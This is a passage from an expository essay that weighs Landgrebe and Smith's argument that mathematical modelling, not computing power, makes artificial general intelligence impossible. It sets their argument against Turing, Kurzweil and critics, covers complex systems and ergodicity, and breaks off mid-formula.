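# Mathematical modelling or computing power: which limits machine intelligence?

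## What does it mean to say that mathematics, not hardware, sets the limit?

What a computer program can do depends on the machine that runs it and on the mathematics it carries out. Some authors hold that the mathematics is what keeps machines from reaching the level of human beings. They reject the assumption, made in many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), that machines will reach that level in time because computers keep getting faster and cheaper, as they always have. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, have made the fullest case for this view. They argue that no computer, however large or fast, will ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to handle the problems humans meet at least about as well as humans do.

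### Algorithms, models and machines

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions for getting from an input to an output without using judgement. For example, one algorithm for finding the largest number in a list is to store the first number, compare the stored number with each of the others in turn, and replace it whenever the other is larger.

A Turing machine is an idealised device for carrying out algorithms, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules for the head. Suppose a row of strokes on the tape stands for a number. To add one, the head moves right past the strokes, writes another in the first blank square and halts. Mathematicians generally accept that this simple machine can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can.

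Turing (1950) explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that one digital computer, with a suitable program, enough storage and enough speed, can mimic any machine that moves in jumps from one definite state to another. A new generation of chips therefore makes computations faster and larger ones feasible, but it does not enlarge the class of things that computers can compute.

A mathematical model is a set of equations or a procedure that uses data about a system to describe or predict its behaviour. An explicit model is one that people write down, such as the rule that a stone falls 4.9 × t² metres in t seconds. This rule predicts a fall of 19.6 metres after two seconds. Someone who did not know it could time a few hundred drops, write the distance as a × tᵇ, and have a computer adjust a and b to minimise the errors. It would find values close to 4.9 and 2. The result is a learned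 model, one whose parameters are fitted to data. A neural network is a learned model with a much more flexible formula and, in the largest cases, many billions of parameters. Landgrebe and Smith call such models "implicit".

Compute is the number of elementary operations available for training or running a program, and storage is the amount of data it can hold. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, while storing the two numbers takes room for 2,000 digits. A hardware limit is a bound on competence set by compute, storage, energy or money. A mathematical limit is a bound that remains however much compute and storage are available, or eases only very slowly as they increase.

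### The claim

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith deny that more processing power and memory will bring about a general AI (p. 8). They assert that what machines can process has an upper bound, which they attribute to "the limits on the possibilities for mathematical modelling" (p. 13). They grant that storage and speed may keep improving impressively, but they think this will not raise the bound.

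Landgrebe and Smith hold that any AI that runs on a computer is a set of models that a Turing machine could compute. They include learned models, since even a model produced by a statistical procedure turns inputs into outputs deterministically once trained and deployed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), a reply to their critics, sets out the argument. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement models, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce that system's behaviour. They contend that the brain is such a system. The core argument did not change between the first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and the second (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025).

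Landgrebe and Smith mean the claim to hold for all time. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they think that getting round the obstacle would require discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of the calculus. The support they offer here is weaker than the comparison implies. Perpetual motion is impossible under laws of thermodynamics that physicists have tested for well over a century. To argue that the mind cannot be modelled, Landgrebe and Smith appeal here to the pessimism of eminent physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, and to the absence of any current proposal for surmounting the obstacles. Their case therefore depends on their premises about complex systems, their term for systems such as organisms and the weather.

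Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not apply to narrow AI. They praise machines' success at translation and image recognition, call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI they consider achievable, and expect narrow AI to go on transforming industry. They accept that a program can beat people at Go, a board game with fixed rules and a confined setting. In the 2026 reply they add large language models, the learned models behind chatbots, to the list of useful partial models, and say these models get syntax mostly right. But they rule out general competence, and in the book they deny that engineers will ever match even the general cognitive performance of a crow. A machine that excels at one task is therefore not a counterexample to their argument, but one that coped with the open-ended range of human problems would be.

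### The case for hardware

The opposite view is that hardware sets the limit. In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the retina, scaled the figure up to the whole brain, and concluded that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". As evidence, he noted that the computers AI researchers used barely gained in power between 1960 and 1990, because budgets fell about as fast as prices. When power began to rise in the 1990s, programs soon read text and recognised speech. He also credited progress in chess to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. But chess is weak evidence, because its rules are already a complete explicit model of the game, so compute was much of what remained to be added.

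Sandberg (2010) laid out the general form of such reasoning as a "hardware argument" in *Why early singularities are softer*, an account of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. In this argument, Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors and more powerful chips, leads to cheap processors with the power of a brain by, say, 2040. Those processors lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and human-level AI leads to an explosion of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith could accept the forecast about processors without weakening their own argument, because they reject the step from processors to AI.

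The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known forecaster to reason from the growth of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers with the capacity to emulate human intelligence (reproduce its behaviour) by about 2010, and effective software models of that intelligence by the mid-2020s. But AI Impacts' review of the book, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, quotes him describing hardware as "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence as "even more critical". In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he remarked that the controversy had already moved to the algorithms.

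Kurzweil argued that the software would arrive on time because brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases were growing at a similar pace, and working models of brain regions followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts objected that he showed software would develop fast in some sense, but did not measure its progress in years or compare it with that of hardware. His dates rest largely on the trend in hardware. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, he still treats cheaper computing as the trend that will directly or indirectly enable almost all the breakthroughs he foresees.

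Kurzweil agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that a machine needs both the right model and the power to run it. They disagree about whether growing computing power helps people find that model. Kurzweil thinks it does, by making better instruments and simulations possible. Landgrebe and Smith deny this, both for explicit models and for the "huge implicit models" that people get by running optimisation algorithms on data.

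### What Turing estimated

The dispute is as old as the field. In his 1950 paper, Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. His prediction included a hardware figure, a storage capacity of about 10⁹.

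Turing measured storage capacity in binary digits, or bits, defining it as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. His figure of 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes, which a personal computer of the year 2000 could hold in its working memory. The Manchester computer he used had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, roughly one six-thousandth of that, and he thought 10⁷ bits was practicable with the techniques of the day. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower values and believed that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of the capacity. He thought machines probably did not need to be faster, since parts of them already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

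Turing wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming" and estimated how much work it would take. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if none of their work had to be discarded. His arithmetic is right, since sixty people at that rate would write about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years, close to the 10⁹ he had set aside for storage.

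He found the prospect unattractive and suggested a shortcut: write a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He noted that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. This is the idea of a learned model, proposed as a remedy for a shortage of programmers.

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) took a similar line in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, their plan for the workshop that launched AI as a field. They allowed that existing machines might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Neither they nor Turing inferred that the obstacle was permanent. The proposal started from the conjecture that people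 could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, which is nearly the opposite of what Landgrebe and Smith maintain.

### Computable, affordable, findable

The claim that mathematics limits machines can mean at least three things. There may be no algorithm that computes the function in question, where a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. An algorithm may exist but take too much time or memory to run. Or a good model that is practical to run may exist, but nobody can find it.

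Turing discussed a case where no algorithm exists. Even a computer with unlimited storage must fail on certain yes-or-no questions about machines, such as whether a given machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. For some machines, the computer will answer wrongly or never answer, however long the interrogator waits, so better hardware does not help.

When a problem is solvable but takes too long, faster hardware helps, but the mathematics of the problem determines how much. McCarthy and colleagues considered problems in which a machine can check a proposed answer mechanically. One way to solve such a problem is to try all possible answers in order, a method they dismissed as inefficient. For example, a combination lock with sixteen digits has 10¹⁶ settings, and every further digit multiplies that number by ten. A machine ten times faster could therefore search a lock with only one more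 digit in the same time.

The falling stone illustrates the difficulty of finding a model. Its law is computable and takes almost no computing power to apply, but a supercomputer in the sixteenth century could not have predicted a fall until someone gave it either the law or the measurements from which to learn it.

Landgrebe and Smith's thesis belongs with this last kind of difficulty. They claim that a complex system's equations, parameters and initial conditions "cannot be obtained", and state that they do not consider its dynamics uncomputable once known. This fits poorly with their book's definition of impossibility. The book distinguishes technical impossibility (today's technology cannot do it) and physical impossibility (the laws of nature forbid it) from mathematical impossibility, its main sense of the word, which must not stem from any shortcoming in data, hardware, software or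 human brains. But a failure to measure the initial state of a brain, with its roughly 10²⁶ particles, is a shortcoming in data. One of their examples of mathematical impossibility also counts against their thesis. No general formula gives the motions of three or more bodies under gravity, yet astronomers predict the positions of the planets by computing them in small steps.

Turing illustrated the difficulty of finding a model with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and he named a thousand years as a reasonable time to investigate. At one reply every two seconds, a thousand years yields about 16 billion replies, fewer than two for every million possible inputs.

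Turing used the example against people who argued that no laws govern human behaviour and that humans therefore cannot be machines. If a thousand years of observation might fail to reveal the law behind a tiny program, a failure to find laws of human behaviour is no evidence that there are none. The same reply works against anyone who infers from the present state of neuroscience that the brain has no adequate model. But the example also gives Landgrebe and Smith some support, because it shows that people can fail to find a model even when it exists and is very small.

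How hard it is to identify the program from its replies depends on computing power. If each unit of storage is one bit, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that size, or about 10³⁰¹. A machine with unlimited power could run them all and discard every one whose replies did not match. If wrong programs matched only by chance, about twenty replies would eliminate nearly all of them. Finding a model of the Manchester program is therefore itself a computation, but one far too large to carry out. Training a neural network is also a search among possible programs, but it takes far less computation because it improves the parameters step by step instead of trying every combination, and it needs only a program that behaves well enough, not the exact one. The exhaustive search is possible in principle because the program in Turing's puzzle has a known size and its rules do not change while the observer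 watches. Landgrebe and Smith deny that human beings have anything like such fixed rules.

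## Why would human intelligence be impossible to model?

Landgrebe and Smith open their 2022 book with a short argument against AGI. In outline it runs:

- A1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of a human being.
- A2. Engineers can build such a machine only by emulating the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system at work) in software.
- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, they need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
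- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid because B4 follows from B1, B2 and B3, and C follows from A1, A2 and B4. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. A1 only defines AGI. Critics dispute A2 and B1 because a machine might be competent without copying or predicting a brain. B2 is the premise that would make the limit mathematical.

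The premise has broadened. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued only that nobody can model human dialogue, and that a machine unable to converse as people do is not an AGI. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) extended the case to any machine that can move about and sustain itself in a natural environment, as an insect does. By 2022 the premise covered every complex system. This makes it easier to refute, because an adequate model of any one complex system would be enough.

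### What B2 rules out

Landgrebe and Smith call the kind of model they have in mind "synoptic and adequate". *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024), a contribution to a symposium on their book, quotes their definitions. A model is synoptic if people can use it to engineer a system or emulate its behaviour, and adequate if what they build with it meets a stated set of requirements. An adequate model may be almost exact, with errors too small to measure, or approximate, with errors that do not matter for the purpose. A temperature forecast that is right to within two degrees is adequate for someone choosing a coat, but not for a fruit grower who has to know whether there will be frost.

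Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, also use weather forecasting as an example of partial emulation, which they think is the most a machine can achieve with a complex system. So they do not deny that people can model such systems in part. Because adequacy depends on the requirements, B2 cannot mean that complex systems have no adequate model for any purpose, since a forecast good enough for deciding whether to take a coat would refute it. It has to mean that no model of the human neurocognitive system will meet the requirements for AGI. The conclusion still follows from this narrower claim, but general facts about complex systems are no longer enough to establish the claim. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that competence requires what partial models leave out.

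### Seven properties

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems using seven properties. Several concern a system's phase space, the space of all its possible states, which has one dimension for each variable needed to describe the system. For example, the phase space of a pendulum swinging in a plane has two dimensions, angle and speed. Simon explains all seven properties, and Landgrebe and Smith illustrated some with everyday examples in 2021.

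1. Evolutionary character: elements, and even kinds of elements, appear and vanish, and the system's boundary shifts. A child who learns to swim can behave in ways that no earlier list of variables covered.
2. Element-dependent interactions: how things affect each other depends on what kind of thing they are. In a living cell, an enzyme called a kinase takes a phosphate group from the molecule ATP and attaches it to a protein, so that each of the three has its own role. Planets, by contrast, all attract each other by the same rule.
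3. Force overlay: the four basic forces of physics act together. In a human body, gravity pulls on the blood, electromagnetic forces drive the chemistry, the strong force holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak force makes a few atoms decay.
4. Non-ergodicity: the average over one long history of the system differs from the average over all its possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith's example is a group of children in a school playground, whose patterns of play can change at any moment and for any number of reasons.
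5. Drivenness: energy from outside keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. Sunlight does this for the weather, and food for an animal.
6. Context-dependence: the elements and their interactions change with the surroundings. A housefly caught behind a window pane behaves erratically, because it cannot adapt to glass.
7. Chaos: tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. If someone hangs one pendulum from the end of another and releases the pair twice from almost the same position, the two motions soon have little in common.

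In a 2024 reply to the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of these seven properties is enough to make a system complex, and that a logic system has none of them. Their critic Simon instead takes B2 to be about systems with all seven, which organisms generally have.

The difference matters for three bodies, such as stars, that move under their mutual gravity. Their motion can be chaotic, even though they need no outside energy and gravity is the only significant force. Their number is also fixed, and so is their phase space, which has eighteen dimensions (three for the position and three for the velocity of each body).

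If one property is enough, then three such bodies form a complex system, and B2 implies that nobody can model them adequately. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's essay on the book, lists the three-body problem among its examples of complex systems. Yet engineers predict the motions of many bodies under gravity well enough to steer spacecraft among them. Simon mentions NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which landed on an asteroid 200 million miles from Earth and sent samples home, and DART, which struck an asteroid 160 metres across and changed its path. So on the one-property reading, B2 is false as a general claim.

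If a system needs all seven properties, the asteroids are not a counterexample. But B3 is then harder to establish, because Landgrebe and Smith must show that the brain has all seven in a way that bears on intelligence. Simon grants this for the sake of argument but has doubts about two of the properties. He asks whether brains show force overlay in the relevant sense. He also notes that some models and brain-imaging data suggest chaotic activity in the cortex, but that researchers can model decisions without chaos.

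Landgrebe and Smith answer the asteroid example by saying that a few natural systems, such as the solar system when one considers only gravity, come close enough to being logic systems. This is reasonable, but it means they can no longer infer from a complex property that a system has no adequate model. Someone has to judge, for each system and purpose, whether an approximation is good enough. Their latest definitions do not help. In the 2026 reply, they define logic systems as those whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, which would include three bodies under gravity. But they also write that complex systems comprise all organisms "and also all of inanimate nature", which would seem to include the planets.

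A similar problem arises with machines. A laptop draws energy from outside and gives it off as heat, and all four forces act in its atoms, so it has at least two of the seven properties if one takes them literally. Landgrebe and Smith address this by considering only a machine's main function. They count a steam engine as a logic system insofar as it drives a locomotive, whose speed the driver can regulate through boiler pressure, and as a complex system insofar as energy dissipates in the boiler.

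But if a laptop's heat does not count because it has nothing to do with computing, the same test should apply to the brain. Rapaport (2024) says in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the question for AI is whether cognition is a complex system, not whether the brain is one. Landgrebe and Smith replied that turbulence in the blood vessels helps keep neurons working and that electric currents spread through the brain in patterns that resemble turbulence. Even if they are right, thinking may not depend on the details of the turbulence, just as a calculation does not depend on how air swirls around a computer's fan.

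### Why these properties might defeat mathematics

The 2021 paper gives the clearest account of why a complex system supposedly cannot be modelled. Landgrebe and Smith argue that every mathematical model must be defined on a space of variables. If the system acquires new variables, the space no longer fits, and the model's predictions get worse, sometimes suddenly. They give the example of a self-driving car that meets a flock of birds flying low over the road while a child runs after a ball. An engineer who had not foreseen such a scene would have given the car no variables for it.

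This is a difficulty for a model with a fixed list of variables, but mathematics does not require a fixed list. A traffic simulation can add a car when one drives in and delete it when it leaves. Physicists describe processes that create and destroy particles with a single space that has room for any number of them. Besides, Landgrebe and Smith accept that everything in a brain obeys the laws of physics. A child who learns to swim does not acquire a new kind of particle or force, so the new variables belong only to a description in terms of skills.

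The remaining difficulty is practical. A description in terms of particles is far too large to use. A description in terms of skills requires rules for how new skills arise. Nobody has found such rules for human beings so far, but this does not show that they cannot be found.

Landgrebe and Smith also point to neuroscience, whose standard textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. They say this is not about to change. But a general textbook is a poor guide to what people can model. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the shape and speed of the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre, and researchers still use them. Landgrebe and Smith could rightly object that this is another partial model, but it shows that mathematics can describe part of the nervous system.

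Astral Codex Ten's reviewer has a better example for their side. Biologists have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but the reviewer writes that nobody can model how the worm behaves. Simulating a few hundred neurons takes little computing power, so hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle. But a map of connections does not show how strong each one is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Biologists may therefore lack measurements rather than mathematics.

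### Three kinds of impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith claim that an adequate model of human intelligence is mathematically impossible, not just technically or physically so. A mathematical impossibility has to rest on a priori reasons, which do not depend on experience. Better technology could overcome a technical impossibility, such as their example of controlled nuclear fusion with a net gain of energy.

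One of their examples of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. The proof that this is impossible is by contradiction. Suppose somebody had written such a predictor. A programmer could then write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted, stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever and running for ever otherwise. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor can exist. The proof does not rely on any experience with computers, and no invention can get round it.

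They misread their example of physical impossibility, the physicist Edward Purcell's scallop theorem. Purcell showed that a swimmer in a highly viscous fluid cannot get anywhere with a stroke that looks the same when run backwards, like the opening and closing of a scallop's shell. They take this to mean that nothing can swim forward in such a fluid. But water is in effect very viscous to something as small as a bacterium, and many bacteria swim through it by turning corkscrew-shaped tails. The theorem rules out only one family of methods, whereas an argument for B2 would have to rule out every way of modelling a complex system, including those that people have not tried.

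The comparison between AGI and a perpetual motion machine has a similar weakness. Physics, rather than mathematics, rules out perpetual motion. Rapaport objects that no known law forbids AGI, and that what Landgrebe and Smith describe is closer to something "so difficult that it might as well be impossible". Nature contains billions of human brains but no perpetual motion machines, so the laws of physics clearly allow matter to be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, accept this and deny only that people can engineer intelligence from a model. In 2024 they attributed this limit to negative results in thermodynamics, but they named no theorem by which the behaviour of energy and entropy restricts what people can model.

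### No known method, or no possible method?

Rapaport divides B2 into two claims: that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems (the "Epistemic Cannot"), and that no such method is possible (the "Logical Cannot"). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support it only with evidence for the first, and that they have nothing like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

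He finds support in their wording. They write that nobody can model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics", and that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". In the 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also limit their claim to "the mathematics which exists today" and allow that people may one day develop suitable methods, if the nature of mathematics and physics changes fundamentally.

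In the book, they expect mathematicians to discover new types of models, but say that leading figures in the field have ruled out the revolution that would be needed. Smith was less definite in a 2022 University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world*, where he said of that revolution only, "We are not holding our breath." The phrase implies that he considers the revolution very unlikely, without claiming that it has been proved impossible.

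Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have been just as pessimistic about physics, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus their descendants invented. The pessimism of eminent physicists shows how hard the problem is, but it does not prove that human intelligence is impossible to model.

Much of the book's case for B2 is a survey in which Landgrebe and Smith explain why each available type of model fails. A survey can support a claim about all possible models only if it is complete, and Rapaport shows that this one has a gap. Landgrebe and Smith state that there are three types of computable mathematical logic, but he names three more, including relevance logic, which AI researchers at the university he shares with Smith had worked on for some forty years. None of the three is a model of the brain, so the omission does not directly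 weaken B2. But a survey that misses existing methods can hardly rule out methods that nobody has invented.

The closest thing to a proof that Rapaport finds is a remark that approximations of complex systems must fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". He takes this to mean that a complete model would need an impractical amount of computing time. But the remark seems to be about errors, which can grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Such growth limits how far ahead a model can predict, but it does not stop the model from behaving realistically. A simulated double pendulum soon diverges from the real one it was meant to follow, but it still moves the way double pendulums do. Simon makes much the same point about hurricanes. A model may fail to predict which houses a particular storm will hit and still produce a storm that behaves like a typical hurricane.

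Rapaport also suspects that the definition of "complex" already contains the conclusion. At one point Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as those that people cannot model well enough for reliable use in technology. If this is what "complex" means, B2 is true by definition and provides no information about the brain, so the whole argument depends on B3. Anyone calling the brain complex would first have to show that it has no adequate model.

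Landgrebe and Smith cite *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems*, by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, for the description. As Rapaport points out, those three promise to refute the view that complex systems are incomprehensible, and call such systems "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith replied that Thurner and his colleagues mean algorithms that run in nature, not in computers. They agreed that the natural processes follow laws but said that people are unable to work out what those laws are, which is the Epistemic Cannot again.

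Rapaport's other main complaint is that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect emulation of the brain, when an imperfect one might be enough. He has some grounds for this. In their book, they say that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine meant to replace humans at complex tasks in natural environments, and they ask that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. In their 2024 reply, they denied ever requiring perfection, and their definition of an adequate model supports them.

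They then restated the argument that human mathematical ability is not sufficient to model any complex system, not even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. Mathematics, they wrote, can describe and predict regularities but not irregularities. They added that the restriction is not technical and almost certainly has a biological basis, since it lies in the foundations of our mathematical skills.

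This answers the charge of perfectionism but creates a new problem. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of mathematical impossibility excludes shortcomings of human brains, and a biological limit on what humans can do in mathematics is such a shortcoming. Biologists would have to establish the limit by evidence, and it would not apply to non-human mathematicians. Landgrebe and Smith also don't say how anyone could tell where the limit lies. Past failure is not a reliable guide, because humans had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before they invented calculus.

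The point about irregularities is also less decisive than it sounds, because events that are individually irregular can be highly regular in aggregate. Nobody can predict when a particular atom of radium will decay, but physicists can predict that about 4 per cent of a gram of radium will decay in a century. To rule out a statistical model of human behaviour, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that behaviour lacks even this aggregate regularity, and their argument for that rests on non-ergodicity.

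### Can a program model only logic systems?

On page 116 of the book, Landgrebe and Smith give a short deduction that would settle the question without a survey. Anything a computer can compute is a combination of a few basic functions, such as adding one to a number. A model built from these functions, they say, is "always a model of a logic system", even when people use it to approximate a complex system. When a computer runs the model, it becomes a process in the computer, which is itself a logic system and not part of the system being approximated. They conclude that no program can be a synoptic and adequate model of a complex system.

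Simon objects that the deduction confuses two meanings of "model". An architect's cardboard house is a physical model, which represents a house by sharing its shape. An equation or a program is a mathematical model, which need not resemble what it describes. A process in a computer is a process in a logic system, but that does not mean it can represent only logic systems, just as the dryness of computer chips does not mean that no program can model rain. A mathematical model is judged by whether its numbers match the behaviour of the thing modelled, and the deduction has no premise about that.

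Simon's counterexample is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rules are simple, but in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. One pattern of five live cells changes irregularly for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Simon asks whether such systems are not complex enough, and computers run them without error.

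He also considers a possible reply from Landgrebe and Smith, that a synoptic and adequate model must predict a system's behaviour without running through it step by step. Complex systems might then have no such models. But a computer can still reproduce a system that people can reproduce only by a full simulation, so Landgrebe and Smith would be conceding most of what they want to deny.

In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith rejected the claim that the Game of Life models complex systems. They said its output can mimic some aspects of a complex system's output, and compared it to Penrose tilings, which never repeat even though people construct them with simple rules. ChatGPT's text also resembles human output to some extent, they argued, but ChatGPT is still not a complex system. Their reason was that nobody can model a complex system mathematically.

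That reason is B2 itself, which the deduction was meant to prove. The reply also addresses a question that Simon had not asked. Rapaport quotes the book's definition of emulating a system as imitating its behaviour by means of something else. To do this, the computer does not have to become a complex system; it only has to produce the right behaviour.

The Game of Life does not refute B2 either. Its rules never change, it receives no energy from outside, and its cells are all of one kind, so it lacks most of the seven properties. It shows that a system can be unpredictable in practice and still computable, but not that people can write a program for a system whose rules they do not know. Simon does not rely on the deduction. He grants B2 for the sake of argument, because of the survey and because mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about dynamical systems.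 But he adds that an adequate model may not have to answer those questions.

### Computable but out of reach

By October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith had responded to an argument from physics by moving away from the deduction on page 116. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer, using quantum mechanics if necessary, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If so, such a computer could simulate the brain, which is a finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that it helps only people who already have the system's equations and initial state. They claim only the "in-practice unobtainability" of the equations, the parameters and the initial conditions, not that the dynamics are uncomputable.

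If a program could model only logic systems, knowing a complex system's equations would be useless, because no program could carry them out. The 2026 position therefore no longer relies on the deduction. It also involves a different kind of impossibility, as becomes clear when the three supposedly impossible things are considered in turn.

The equations needed to model the brain depend on the level of description. Most physicists think that quantum mechanics provides the equations for the particles in ordinary matter, although Landgrebe and Smith maintain that modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature. For neurons and skills, people have equations for some parts but not others. They may never find the missing equations, but it is logically possible that they will.

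The parameters include the strengths of the connections between neurons. The human brain has about 100 trillion of these connections, according to Astral Codex Ten's reviewer, and no instrument can measure all their strengths in a living brain. This is a technical impossibility in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, like fusion power. Hardware could matter here, because one way to estimate parameters that nobody can measure is to fit them to recordings of behaviour, which takes compute.

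The initial condition, as they describe it, is the quantum state of all the brain's particles. This cannot be known even in principle, because quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to determine the complete unknown state of a single object. But this physical impossibility is probably irrelevant. People remain intelligent after a night's sleep, a cup of coffee or a knock on the head, all of which change the state of an enormous number of particles, so intelligence cannot depend on one exact state.

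Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. Neither limitation would be a defect for AGI, because a machine that followed the trajectory of a competent person would be competent. A human life is also a single trajectory, and people do not have a model that predicts their surroundings to that standard either.

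None of these obstacles is a priori in the way that the halting problem is. Yet Landgrebe and Smith describe their thesis as "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI. To show that people will never obtain what they cannot obtain in practice now, Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why the practice cannot improve. For explicit models, the 2026 reply contains little more than their belief that the human mind cannot create the necessary mathematics. For learned models, which do not require anyone to write down the equations, they do argue that data from a non-ergodic process can never represent what a machine will meet later.

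## Can a machine learn from the past of a system that keeps changing?

In their 2026 reply, Landgrebe and Smith state their argument against learned models formally. If they are right that data from a non-ergodic process never represent its future, more data and more compute will not help.

### What ergodicity means

Tossing a fair coin is an ergodic process, because the average over one long history is the same as the average across all possible histories. If a thousand people each toss the coin once, about half of them get heads, and one person who tosses it a thousand times also gets heads about half the time. Now suppose that each person first draws a bent coin from a bag and always tosses that one. Half the coins land heads 20 per cent of the time and the other half 80 per cent. About half of all the tosses are still heads, but the process is non-ergodic, because each person's own long-run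 average is either 20 or 80 per cent.

Landgrebe and Smith use the standard mathematical definition of ergodicity, which starts from a set of possible states and a rule that moves the system from one state to the next without changing the overall probabilities. The system is ergodic if every region that its histories neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1. In the bent-coin example, the histories with the 20 per cent coin form such a region, and its probability is one half. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, time averages converge to expected values for almost every starting point.

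Landgrebe and Smith also define non-ergodicity for a single measured quantity. A process is non-ergodic with respect to that quantity if its time average never settles, or has a positive probability of settling on something other than the expected value.

### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

Their numerical example comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes some money on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Each win multiplies the whole sum by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor per round is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the mean sum grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

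After 100 rounds the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. A few extremely lucky players account for the high mean. Someone who wins 70 rounds ends up with about 470,000 times the stake, but only about one player in 25,000 wins 70 or more.

So a player who relied on the mean would badly misjudge the game. But being non-ergodic doesn't make the gamble harder to model. The model consists of two numbers and a fair coin, which are enough to calculate any odds in the game. A player needs at least 56 wins in 100 rounds to come out ahead, for example, and the chance of that is about 14 per cent. A program could learn the game from one player's accounts by dividing each balance by the one before, which would give 1.5 about half the time and 0.6 the other half. These ratios form an ergodic process even though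 the balances do not, so whether the gamble counts as ergodic depends on which quantity someone records.

Landgrebe and Smith foresee this objection and reply that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they say lack recurrent patterns. That may be true of some systems, but it changes the argument, because the obstacle to learning is then the lack of recurrent patterns, and a non-ergodic process can have many of them. In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith did not make this distinction and wrote that no laws can be deduced from a non-ergodic system however long anyone observes it, a claim to which the gamble is a counterexample.

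### Training error and future error

The formal argument connects ergodicity to machine learning through two kinds of risk. A loss function ℓ gives a number to each mistake, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The empirical risk of a model f is its average loss on the n examples in the training data:

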